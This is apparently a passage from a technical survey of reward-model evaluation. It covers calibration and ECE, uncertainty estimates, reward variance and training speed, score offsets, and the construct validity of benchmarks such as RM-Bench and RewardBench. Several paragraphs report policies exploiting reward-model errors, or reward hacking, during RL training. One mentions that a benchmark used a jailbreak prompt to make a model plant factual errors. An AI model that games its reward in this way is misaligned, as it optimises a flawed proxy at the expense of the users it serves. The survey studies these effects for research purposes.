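Checking a reward model's calibration takes only one vote per pair, while estimating the noise ceiling takes several. The ceiling depends on how far each pair is from an even split. Calibration depends only on the average split within a group of pairs, which single votes estimate without bias. If a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance that people will choose the first answer in each of 1,000 pairs, they will choose it in about 700, give or take 14.

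However, one vote per pair isn't enough to confirm that each prediction is right. If half of those 1,000 pairs split 90/10 and the other half 50/50, people still choose the first answer 70% of the time. A model can therefore have a low ECE even if it can't distinguish pairs that people disagree on from pairs they agree on, as with the Bradley–Terry models that Zhang and colleagues trained on majority labels.

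The order of the answers also matters. Preference datasets list a chosen and a rejected answer, and Shen and colleagues show that using the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives one answer a 70% chance of being chosen in each of ten pairs, and people choose that answer in seven. The chosen answer then has a probability of 70% in the seven pairs the model gets right and 30% in the three it gets wrong. Accuracy is 100% in the 70% bin and 0% in the 30% bin, so the model appears to have an ECE of 0.30 even though it is perfectly calibrated.

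Their solution is to enter each pair twice, once with the chosen answer first and once with it second. The first answer then wins in seven of the ten entries in the 70% bin and three of the ten in the 30% bin, so the ECE is zero, as it should be. Always using the probability of the answer the model scores higher gives the same ECE, but entering each pair twice covers the whole range from 0% to 100%. The duplicate entries add no information, so they don't reduce the sampling error.

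Binning can bias ECE in either direction. Wide bins hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives the first answer a 62% chance of being preferred in some pairs and a 78% chance in an equal number of others, and people choose the first answer in 70% of both groups. A bin from 60% to 80% then shows no error. If all predictions go into a single bin and every pair is entered in both orders, ECE is zero for every model.

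Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because the observed frequency in a small bin differs from the true one by chance, and every difference adds to the ECE. With predictions near 70% and 200 pairs per bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.026. With 20 pairs per bin, it is about 0.08. An ECE of 0.08 may reflect miscalibration or only noise, and ECEs from papers that use different bins or benchmarks of different sizes aren't comparable. The Brier score and log loss don't require bins.

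### Label noise lowers confidence more than accuracy

When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, most of their reward models lost little accuracy, but the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. If a share p of people prefers the first answer, flipping 30% of the labels at random changes the share of labels favouring it to 0.3 + 0.4p. A unanimous pair becomes a 70/30 split, and a 60/40 pair becomes 54/46. With enough data, a model would still choose the right answers, but its predicted probabilities would never exceed 70%. Models trained on HH-RLHF and on votes from Chatbot Arena approached 50% faster than the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with.

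Calibration improved at the same time. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback had an ECE of 0.183 on RewardBench with the original labels and 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The flips added no useful information, but the original model was presumably overconfident on RewardBench, and the noise happened to reduce its confidence. If half the labels were flipped, they would contain no information, and the ECE could be even lower.

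### Uncertainty-aware reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four methods that add an uncertainty to each score:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model, with the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty.
- An ensemble of eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's layers.
- A model trained with DPO and run 20 times, with random parts of its final internal representation switched off each time.
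- A Bayesian linear layer, whose uncertainty is larger for answers unlike those in the training data.

The researchers tuned the methods on UltraFeedback, repeated the training on two other preference datasets, and tested on RewardBench. They used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for the adapter and DPO methods.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better starting from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model than from a general Qwen 3 model.

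Expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.10, but the researchers considered only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The results therefore show what developers can achieve if they select for calibration, not how well calibrated ordinary reward models are. Of the two models the paper examines most closely, the smaller one made predictions that clustered around 50% and were slightly overconfident when further from 50%.

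Each method also produces an interval around each score, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. *RewardUQ* ranks the models by

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. If its intervals had no width, so that it was confident about everything, the score would be 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. The measure can therefore favour a model that never expresses doubt over one whose doubts are informative.

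### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out the Ties domain. They converted each model's four scores for a prompt into probabilities that each answer is the best, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. An answer with score r gets a probability of e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four answers. (The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, which would not give valid probabilities for negative scores.) They then pooled all the probabilities, sorted them into ten bins of equal width, and compared the probabilities in each bin with how often those answers were correct.

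Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The ranking by expected calibration error (ECE) correlated more strongly with the overall leaderboard score than with any domain score, though not perfectly. The domain correlations were strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and Precise Instruction Following. The paper suggests that correctness is more gradual in Focus and Safety, whereas one small error can make a mathematical answer wrong, so confidence may track quality less closely in math.

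Part of the correlation between ECE and accuracy is automatic. A model that always gives its top-ranked answer nearly 100% and the other three nearly 0% has an ECE on this test of (1 − a)/2, where a is its accuracy. That is 0.20 at 60% accuracy and 0.08 at 84%. Among such models, the more accurate one has the lower ECE, even though each is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Thies and colleagues conclude that calibration measures something that accuracy misses, but a comparison between models of equal accuracy would be stronger evidence.

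RewardBench 2 also has one correct answer per question instead of a distribution of votes, so the test shows whether models are less confident when they are likely to be wrong, but not whether a prediction of 60% matches a 60/40 split among people.

A reward model that is calibrated on pairs can still be miscalibrated when it predicts which of several answers a user will like best. Suppose half of all users want a short answer and half want a long one, and a prompt has one short answer and two equally good long ones. Users split 50/50 on every pair, so a reward model that gives all three answers the same score is calibrated on pairs. With equal scores, the Plackett–Luce model gives each answer a one-in-three chance of being a user's favourite, but half the users like the short one best.

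### Training on the strength of preferences

Annotators often record how much better one answer is, and standard Bradley–Terry training ignores this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this information much as the Rao–Kupper model handles ties, but with more thresholds. Six thresholds divide the range of possible margins into seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and the model learns the scores and thresholds together.

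They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, one with this method and one with plain Bradley–Terry, and examined both models' mistakes on RewardBench.

| | Plain Bradley–Terry | Strength levels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 433 | 282 |
| Average margin in favour of the wrong answer | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest such margin | about 20 | below 2.5 |

If a reward model scores the wrong answer 3.83 higher than the right one, the Bradley–Terry model gives the wrong answer a 98% chance of being preferred. A single error with a margin of 20 adds 20 to the total log loss, about as much as 29 predictions of 50%.

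Afsharrad and colleagues describe the 87% fall in the average margin on wrong pairs as better calibration, but it may partly reflect a change of scale. Their method penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small. Dividing all of the Bradley–Terry model's scores by 7.6 would shrink that margin just as much without changing which pairs the model gets wrong, so the fall in the number of errors can't come from a change of scale. A fairer comparison would divide the average margin on wrong pairs by the average margin on right ones, or report log loss.

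### Can one temperature repair the probabilities?

If a model's only fault is the scale of its scores, dividing every margin by a constant T, called the temperature, corrects it. The best T is the one that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs. The model in the first table that predicts 99% on 60/40 pairs needs T = 11.3, which changes its prediction to 60% and lowers its log loss from 1.85 to 0.67, the best possible value. Accuracy stays the same because dividing by T doesn't change the order of the answers.

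Fitting a useful temperature requires held-out pairs. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on the training pairs already finds the best scale for them, since otherwise multiplying all scores by a constant would lower the loss further. A temperature fitted to the training pairs would therefore be close to 1, even if the model had memorised their labels and was badly overconfident on new pairs.

One temperature can't repair errors that differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose half the pairs are poems and half are mathematical answers, and the best single temperature is 5.8:

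| Kind of pair | People who choose the model's favourite | Original prediction | Prediction with T = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 60% | 99% | 69% |
| Mathematics | 95% | 73% | 54% |

The average log loss falls from 1.11 to 0.65, but the prediction for mathematics gets worse. With a separate temperature for each kind of pair, both predictions would be right and the log loss would be 0.44. However, no rescaling of the margins can help if a model gives the same margin to two pairs when people are unanimous on one and divided on the other.

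The published evidence on real reward models is indirect. Shen and colleagues found that ECE fell after they flipped labels, which suggests that much of the original error was excess confidence. A temperature could have reduced that excess without damaging the training data. Thies and colleagues also tested a method that learns a separate classifier for each pair of items, such as two political parties or two films, and corrects the probabilities with a fitted offset and a fitted slope, which works like a temperature. It was the best calibrated method on pairs in their survey and film data, but calibration became poor when they converted the pairwise probabilities into probabilities of whole rankings.

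Afsharrad and colleagues argue that later correction can't replace joint training. They froze three reward models trained in other ways, fitted the six thresholds afterwards, and predicted the strength of preference in 448 new pairs. The best of the three came within one level of the annotators' rating on 48.7% of the pairs, compared with 72.5% for joint training. But they fitted the thresholds on the same pairs that had trained the reward models, so the thresholds may have been wrong for new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs would test later correction better.

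### Where confidence matters

Calibration affects the result when developers combine reward models. Suppose one model favours the first answer by a margin of 4.6 and another favours the second by 1.4, but on such pairs people agree with the first model 60% of the time and with the second 80%. The margins add up to 3.2 in favour of the first answer. Rescaling the first model's margin to its proper value of 0.4 reverses the decision, with a total of 1.0 in favour of the second answer. (Adding margins assumes that the models' errors are unrelated.)

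An ensemble's uncertainty estimate can also be wrong because Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the zero point of the scores. If one member scores two answers 10 and 9 and another scores them 0 and −1, they agree on the margin, but the standard deviation of their scores for each answer is about 7. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that keeps scores close to zero.

Developers can also use confidence to decide when to ask a human, for example by accepting the reward model's label only when the model gives it a probability of at least 90%. If the model is calibrated, no more than 10% of the accepted labels will differ from a human vote. With the overconfident model in the first table, developers would accept every label, and 40% of them would differ from the human vote.

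A probability near 50%, however, doesn't show whether another label would be useful. Another label would teach the model little if people are divided, but it could teach the model a lot if this kind of answer is unfamiliar to it. An ensemble can help distinguish the two cases. If all its members predict 50%, people are probably divided, whereas if some predict 95% and others 5%, the training data probably didn't settle the question. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents a 2026 reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale. A wide distribution is meant to indicate low confidence, and one with several peaks can represent disagreement between annotators. The paper's main results are gains in accuracy, which don't show whether the distributions are right.

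Conservative optimisation subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each score, so that training relies less on rewards that may be wrong. Suppose answer A scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and answer B scores 2.4 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 1.5 for A and 2.1 for B, so B ranks higher. If the method understated both uncertainties by a factor of five, A would rank higher, with 2.7 to B's 2.34. *RewardUQ* lists conservative optimisation and the selection of pairs for labelling as reasons to want good uncertainty estimates, but it tests neither. ECE is only weakly linked to the ground-truth reward that a policy loses in training.

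Best-of-n sampling with a single reward model uses only the order of the scores, so calibration matters only if the system also uses the probabilities, for instance to stop sampling once an answer seems good enough. In RLHF, dividing all scores by a constant T has the same effect as multiplying the drift penalty λ by T. Tuning λ therefore already compensates for scores that are all too large or too small by the same factor, but not for errors that differ between prompts or for differences in reward variance.

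## What is lost by ignoring the size of the scores?

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two answers a reward model scores higher, but RLHF also uses how far apart the scores are. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the average for the policy's answers to the same prompt, and less likely if it is below. The size of the change depends on the distance from that average. A reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still train a policy very slowly if its scores are close together.

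### From scores to updates

The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that training without a drift penalty changes an answer's logit at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

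Suppose a policy gives each of four answers, A, B, C and D, with a probability of 25%. A "narrow" reward model ranks all four correctly, with scores 0.01 apart. A "wide" one spaces its scores 1 apart but puts B and C in the wrong order.

| Answer | Ground-truth reward | Narrow model's score | Distance from average | Wide model's score | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.03 | +0.015 | 3 | +1.5 |
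| B | 2 | 0.02 | +0.005 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | −0.005 | 2 | +0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −0.015 | 0 | −1.5 |

The narrow model has an accuracy of 100%, and the wide one gets five of the six pairs right, or 83%. The wide model wrongly pushes B down and C up, but it also pushes A up and D down a hundred times as hard as the narrow model does, so the ground-truth reward at first rises 80 times as fast with the wide model as with the narrow one.

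In "What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?", Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average score for that prompt. The reward variance is 0.000125 for the narrow model and 1.25 for the wide one. It equals half the average squared margin between two answers drawn independently from the policy.

Reward variance depends on the policy too. If the policy instead gives B and C 49% each and A and D 1% each, the pair that the wide model gets wrong supplies nearly all of the training signal. The wide model's reward variance is still 0.29, ten thousand times the narrow model's, but training with it now lowers the ground-truth reward at first, while training with the narrow model slowly raises it. A high reward variance therefore lets the policy change quickly, but the change can make the ground-truth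 reward worse.

### Why low variance makes training slow

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

This holds for the ground-truth reward as well as for the reward model's own score. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. For policies with one logit per answer, the paper gives a stronger bound, with the minimum time inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. By that bound, the minimum is 100 times as long for the narrow model as for the wide one.

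The proof starts from the fact that if all the likely answers have nearly the same score, moving probability from one to another barely changes the average score, so the gradient is close to zero. This wouldn't matter much if the gradient grew quickly, so the harder part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, which keeps the gradient small for a long time.

The theorem assumes bounded scores, infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The constant also depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, so in theory a network could escape the slow phase if that response grew a lot during training. The bound gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

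One of two further theorems about policies with one logit per answer shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains it fast. The inaccurate model gives the top score to one very good answer and scores all the others close to zero, in the wrong order. Training time is then roughly proportional to 1/π, where π is the starting probability of the good answer, so training is fast only if the policy already gives that answer occasionally.

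The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose two reward models each reward a different good answer and score everything else −1. A policy that often gives one of these answers and almost never the other will learn quickly from the model that rewards its common answer, and hardly at all from the other model. For a policy with the opposite probabilities, the other model is better.

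These extreme cases prove that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast training, but not that training with an accurate reward model is usually slow. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, and Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one in that setting.

### The experiments

The team tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They trained it with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer's score with the average score of the other samples for the same prompt. ArmoRM supplied the ground-truth reward. Five reward models were trained on answer pairs labelled by ArmoRM, and they differed in the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself ("on-policy") rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which didn't change how it ranked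 the answers to any prompt. The team put all the reward models on the same overall scale before using them to train the policy.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
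| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken ArmoRM raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models even worked better than ArmoRM itself. But with longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, because the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained on accurate reward models also typically reached a given ground-truth reward with less drift from the starting policy.

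After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers had one of −0.28. But this covers only six reward models, including the deliberately shrunken one. The other five have exactly the same order by reward variance as by on-policy accuracy, so only the artificial model separates the two explanations. The correlation with variance was also much weaker in the paper's other versions of the experiment:

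| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores normalised differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground-truth reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' training data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The combined measure, which averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of answer, has the highest correlation in every row. This fits the theory better than the result for variance alone, because variance affects how fast a policy improves and accuracy affects whether it moves in the right direction.

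In another set of experiments, the team trained each of six policies with four public reward models and ranked the reward models by the ground-truth reward that resulted. For the three policies with about one billion parameters, a different reward model came first each time. For the three with about three billion, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the four, always came first, though once by a margin smaller than the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the lowest accuracy for all six policies. It produced the largest increase in its own score every time, but it always ranked third or last.

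Independent evidence is indirect. Malik and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on the policy. Their RLHF results varied with whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of language models. Shang and colleagues, from the same group as Razin, trained four policies with 13 reward models. No version of accuracy they tried had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gain in ground-truth reward. That supports the doubts about accuracy, but they compared versions of accuracy with each other and did not compare accuracy with reward variance.

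### Can rescaling fix the problem?

Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 100 would solve its problem, because it would then have the same reward variance as the wide model without the ranking error.

However, Razin and colleagues had already put their reward models on one scale, so scale doesn't explain the differences in their results. In their preliminary runs, multiplying the rewards didn't change the trends. They point out that if sampling noise dominates the estimated gradient, a larger multiplier amplifies the noise too. Their optimiser, Adam, also divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This cancels most of the effect of multiplying all the rewards by the same number, except for the change in their weight relative to the drift penalty.

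A single multiplier also can't correct differences between prompts. Multiplying all of the shrunken ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 would restore the half that were shrunk but make the other half 1,000 times too large.

GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, can correct for scores that are too small. In its standard form, it samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the scores for a prompt are 1,000 times too small, so is the standard deviation, and the error cancels. Razin and colleagues showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can fail, but they used a method without this correction. They ran GRPO only with the public reward models. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover GRPO either, since it assumes that training follows the gradient of the plain average reward.

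The GRPO runs show that standardising rewards doesn't make all reward models equally good. Training Pythia-1B with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised the ground-truth reward by 0.131, compared with 0.067 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, although both reward models had an on-policy accuracy of 70.0%. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lower reward variance, so higher variance doesn't explain its larger gain.

Standardising scores within each group can exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose four equally good condolence letters score 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499, and four attempts at a proof score 5, 0, 0 and −5. Both groups become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training gives as much weight to a meaningless difference between letters as to the difference between a right and a wrong proof. With only two answers per group, the higher score becomes +1 and the lower −1 whatever the margin, so the update uses only their order, which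 is what accuracy measures.

With larger groups, the relative spacing of the answers still matters. Here are two more reward models that rank the answers A to D correctly:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with one clear winner | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| After standardising | +1.73 | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.66 |
| Scores with one clear loser | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| After standardising | +0.66 | +0.58 | +0.50 | −1.73 |

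Both sets of scores have an accuracy of 100% and, if all four answers are equally likely, a reward variance of 1.58, so neither measure can distinguish them. But the "clear winner" scores train the policy towards A alone, while the "clear loser" scores mostly train it away from D and raise the probabilities of B and C almost as much as that of A. Which set is better depends on the ground-truth reward and the policy. Shang and colleagues prove that some errors in the scores speed up training.

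*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several methods of training reward models, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and UltraRM-13b as the ground truth. Three of the methods gave similar results in best-of-n sampling, but with two of them the policy quickly got worse during PPO. The spacing between scores could be part of the reason, because it can matter in PPO but not in best-of-n. The paper attributes the decline to reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. PPO can also move the policy towards answers that it rarely gave at the start, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spacing.

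### The missing zero point

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has no fixed zero. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, the loss contains only the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer's scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 may be good for one prompt and bad for another. Training a reward model to predict absolute ratings fixes the zero, because adding 10 to its predictions would make them wrong.

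The lack of a fixed zero in reward scores has little effect on RLHF. If every score for a prompt rises by 10, the average rises by 10 too, and each answer stays the same distance from it. RLOO and GRPO cancel this offset by comparing answers to the same prompt. PPO usually subtracts a learned estimate of the expected score, so an unpredictable offset adds noise until the estimate adjusts.

Offsets can, however, distort comparisons of reward variance. In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts. If a reward model's offsets vary a lot between prompts, this standard deviation is large, and dividing by it makes the spread within each prompt look small. The alternative normalisation in the table of correlations avoids this by using only the spread within prompts. It also gives every reward model the same average variance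 during training, so average variance can't explain the remaining differences.

The zero point matters most when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a dataset or to discard every answer below a fixed score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated answers. Six public reward models each selected 454 of the 1,512 answers. Each model's selection averaged between 3.20 and 3.33 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

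The researchers then removed each prompt's offset by subtracting the reward model's average score on twelve separately generated answers to that prompt. This can't change pairwise accuracy, but it lowered the helpfulness of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was largest for two Skywork models trained on preference pairs. The offsets must have contained information about which prompts had better answers, although Bradley–Terry training doesn't require them to. Perhaps reward models learn to recognise faults, such as factual errors, that lower the score on any prompt.

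Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained matched versions of Qwen3-1.7B on HelpSteer ratings. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences in rating between its answers, and another learned only the differences. The differences-only version had higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%, but the answers it selected had an average rating 0.118 points lower. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore mean picking the worse model for filtering a dataset.

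A training penalty that keeps scores close to zero, like the one in *RewardUQ*, doesn't necessarily make scores comparable across prompts. If it pulls the average score of every pair towards zero, two bad answers to one prompt will get about the same average as two good answers to another.

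## Does a high score show that the reward model has learned what people value?

A high score shows that a reward model can predict the labels on one set of pairs. That alone is weak evidence that it has learned what people value, because a model can also predict labels from an answer's length, its formatting, or patterns introduced when researchers built the benchmark.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem in testing intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to assess a test's construct validity, the degree to which it captures the quality it is meant to measure, when no accepted criterion fully defines that quality. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the idea to computer systems that use something recordable, such as arrests, in place of something people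 care about, such as crime.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language-model evaluations fail, distinguishes several kinds of evidence. For a reward model, they amount to these questions:

- Content validity: do the test pairs cover the kinds of answer the model will have to score?
- Convergent validity: does accuracy agree with other measures of the same quality?
- Discriminant validity: is accuracy distinct from measures of other things, such as a taste for long answers?
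- Predictive validity: do more accurate reward models train better policies? Only training experiments can answer this.

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that only about a third compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) made this comparison for 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts do. But rankings from different safety benchmarks often correlated weakly, and rankings from "knowledge" benchmarks matched those from "reasoning" benchmarks about as well as they matched each other. Reward-model benchmarks could have the same problem, since a reward model may lead on five of them just because it is built on a stronger language model.

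### From a label to a reward signal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a mole that has changed shape and gets two answers. One warmly says it's probably nothing, and the other recommends seeing a doctor. The user votes for the warm one. A developer who trains a chatbot on this vote relies on a chain of inferences.

The developer first assumes that the label reflects a preference, rather than haste or the answer's position on the screen. Accuracy reliably above 50% on new pairs gives this assumption some support, because it shows that the labels follow some pattern, which random clicks would not. But the pattern might be a habit of skimming and picking the longer answer.

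The next assumption is that the preference reflects the user's interests or values, so that the user would still hold it after learning more about moles. High accuracy is not evidence for this, because the label doesn't show whether the user was well informed. If the user chose the reassuring answer, a reward model that favours it is scored as correct either way.

Finally, the developer assumes that a model that orders this pair well will also give a good reward signal. To do that, it must score the policy's own answers sensibly, including unusual ones that the policy learns to produce because they score highly. Accuracy is evidence of this only to the extent that the test pairs resemble those answers.

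When labels come from checking whether answers are correct, they don't record anyone's preference. The developer then has to argue that people value correct answers, which is easy for arithmetic but harder for a request for comfort.

### Do the pairs resemble the answers met in training?

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) produced the wrong answers in *RM-Bench* in two ways. For 129 chat questions, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write a good answer and then used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions. For 529 mathematics problems and 228 coding problems, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one right and one wrong, using reference answers and unit tests to tell them apart. In the mathematics and coding problems, the model made the errors without being told to, as a policy does during training.

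One planted error in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scores the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so the pair counts as correct in the accuracy score. But the model gives 4.66 to a longer version with the same error.

Natural errors might be harder to detect, because a reward model built on a language model similar to the one that made the errors may give the faulty reasoning a high score. RM-Bench's first results are consistent with this. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. But a later model that Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference scored 75.4% on chat and 84.5% on mathematics. The subject and the type of error change together in RM-Bench, so neither result isolates the effect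 of natural errors. A better test would compare planted and natural errors on the same mathematics problems.

The source of the correct answers can also affect the score. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning models, reports that *RewardBench* pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from GPT-4. The human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a reward model could tell the two apart without checking any mathematics. It can't use this difference during RLHF, because the policy writes every answer.

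A newer benchmark, RewardMATH, removes most of the clue by having GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution. It also requires the correct solution to outscore nine wrong ones rather than one. Accuracy on the original pairs exceeded 95%, but most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH, where random scoring would get 10%. The extra wrong solutions can't explain the whole drop, because a model that outscores each wrong solution 95% of the time must outscore all nine at least 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 55% of the time, however its errors are related.

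### Length, style and other shortcuts

In open preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen 56–63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice*. Always picking the longer answer would therefore beat random guessing on all of these datasets. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

RM-Bench measures the effect of style by presenting each answer in three styles. GPT-4o first writes a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. It then removes the formatting to make a plain version, and summarises that to make a concise one. In chat, the correct answers in these styles average 423, 351 and 40 tokens (word fragments) respectively. The correct answer has a richer style than the incorrect one in Easy pairings, the same style in Normal pairings and a plainer style in Hard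 pairings.

| Reward model or rule | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer (approximate) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
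| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |

Style affects Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's choices about as much as correctness does. The model's odds of picking the correct answer are about 8 to 1 when style favors that answer and 0.87 to 1 when style favors the wrong one. If each factor multiplies the odds independently, correctness does so by about 2.7 and style by about 3. These are rough averages over very different subjects. The model scores 95.7% on safety overall, but 28.4% on Hard mathematics and 30.7% on Hard code.

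The paper's abstract gives 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art models under style interference, but that figure is the Hard score of a single model, the one with the best overall mean. Liu, Yao and colleagues scored SOLAR, a chat model, by the probabilities it assigns to answers. It gets 69.4% on Hard pairs and, unlike the others, does worse when the correct answer has the richer style.

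The two Gemma models show that reward models with similar overall accuracy can differ widely on particular kinds of pairs. *Patterning in Practice* estimated how each training pair affected the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, then reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs fell from 45 points to 17. The reweighting also made accuracy collapse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

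Readers often want detail, so a reward model that prefers it isn't always mistaken. The preference becomes a confound when the model rewards length that doesn't help the reader. RM-Bench tests for this by making the longer answer wrong, but Land and Bikel's audit raised doubts about many of its Hard chat labels. The low Hard scores in mathematics are stronger evidence of bias, because it is harder to justify preferring an answer whose final result is wrong.

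Other shortcuts come from how researchers assemble the pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues list two in *RewardBench*. In its mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it under an "Answer" heading. For some Chat-Hard prompts, GPT-4 decided which answer was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. *reWordBench* (2025) tested how robust the scores are by paraphrasing and otherwise transforming *RewardBench* inputs. Accuracy fell substantially across models, and their ranking changed.

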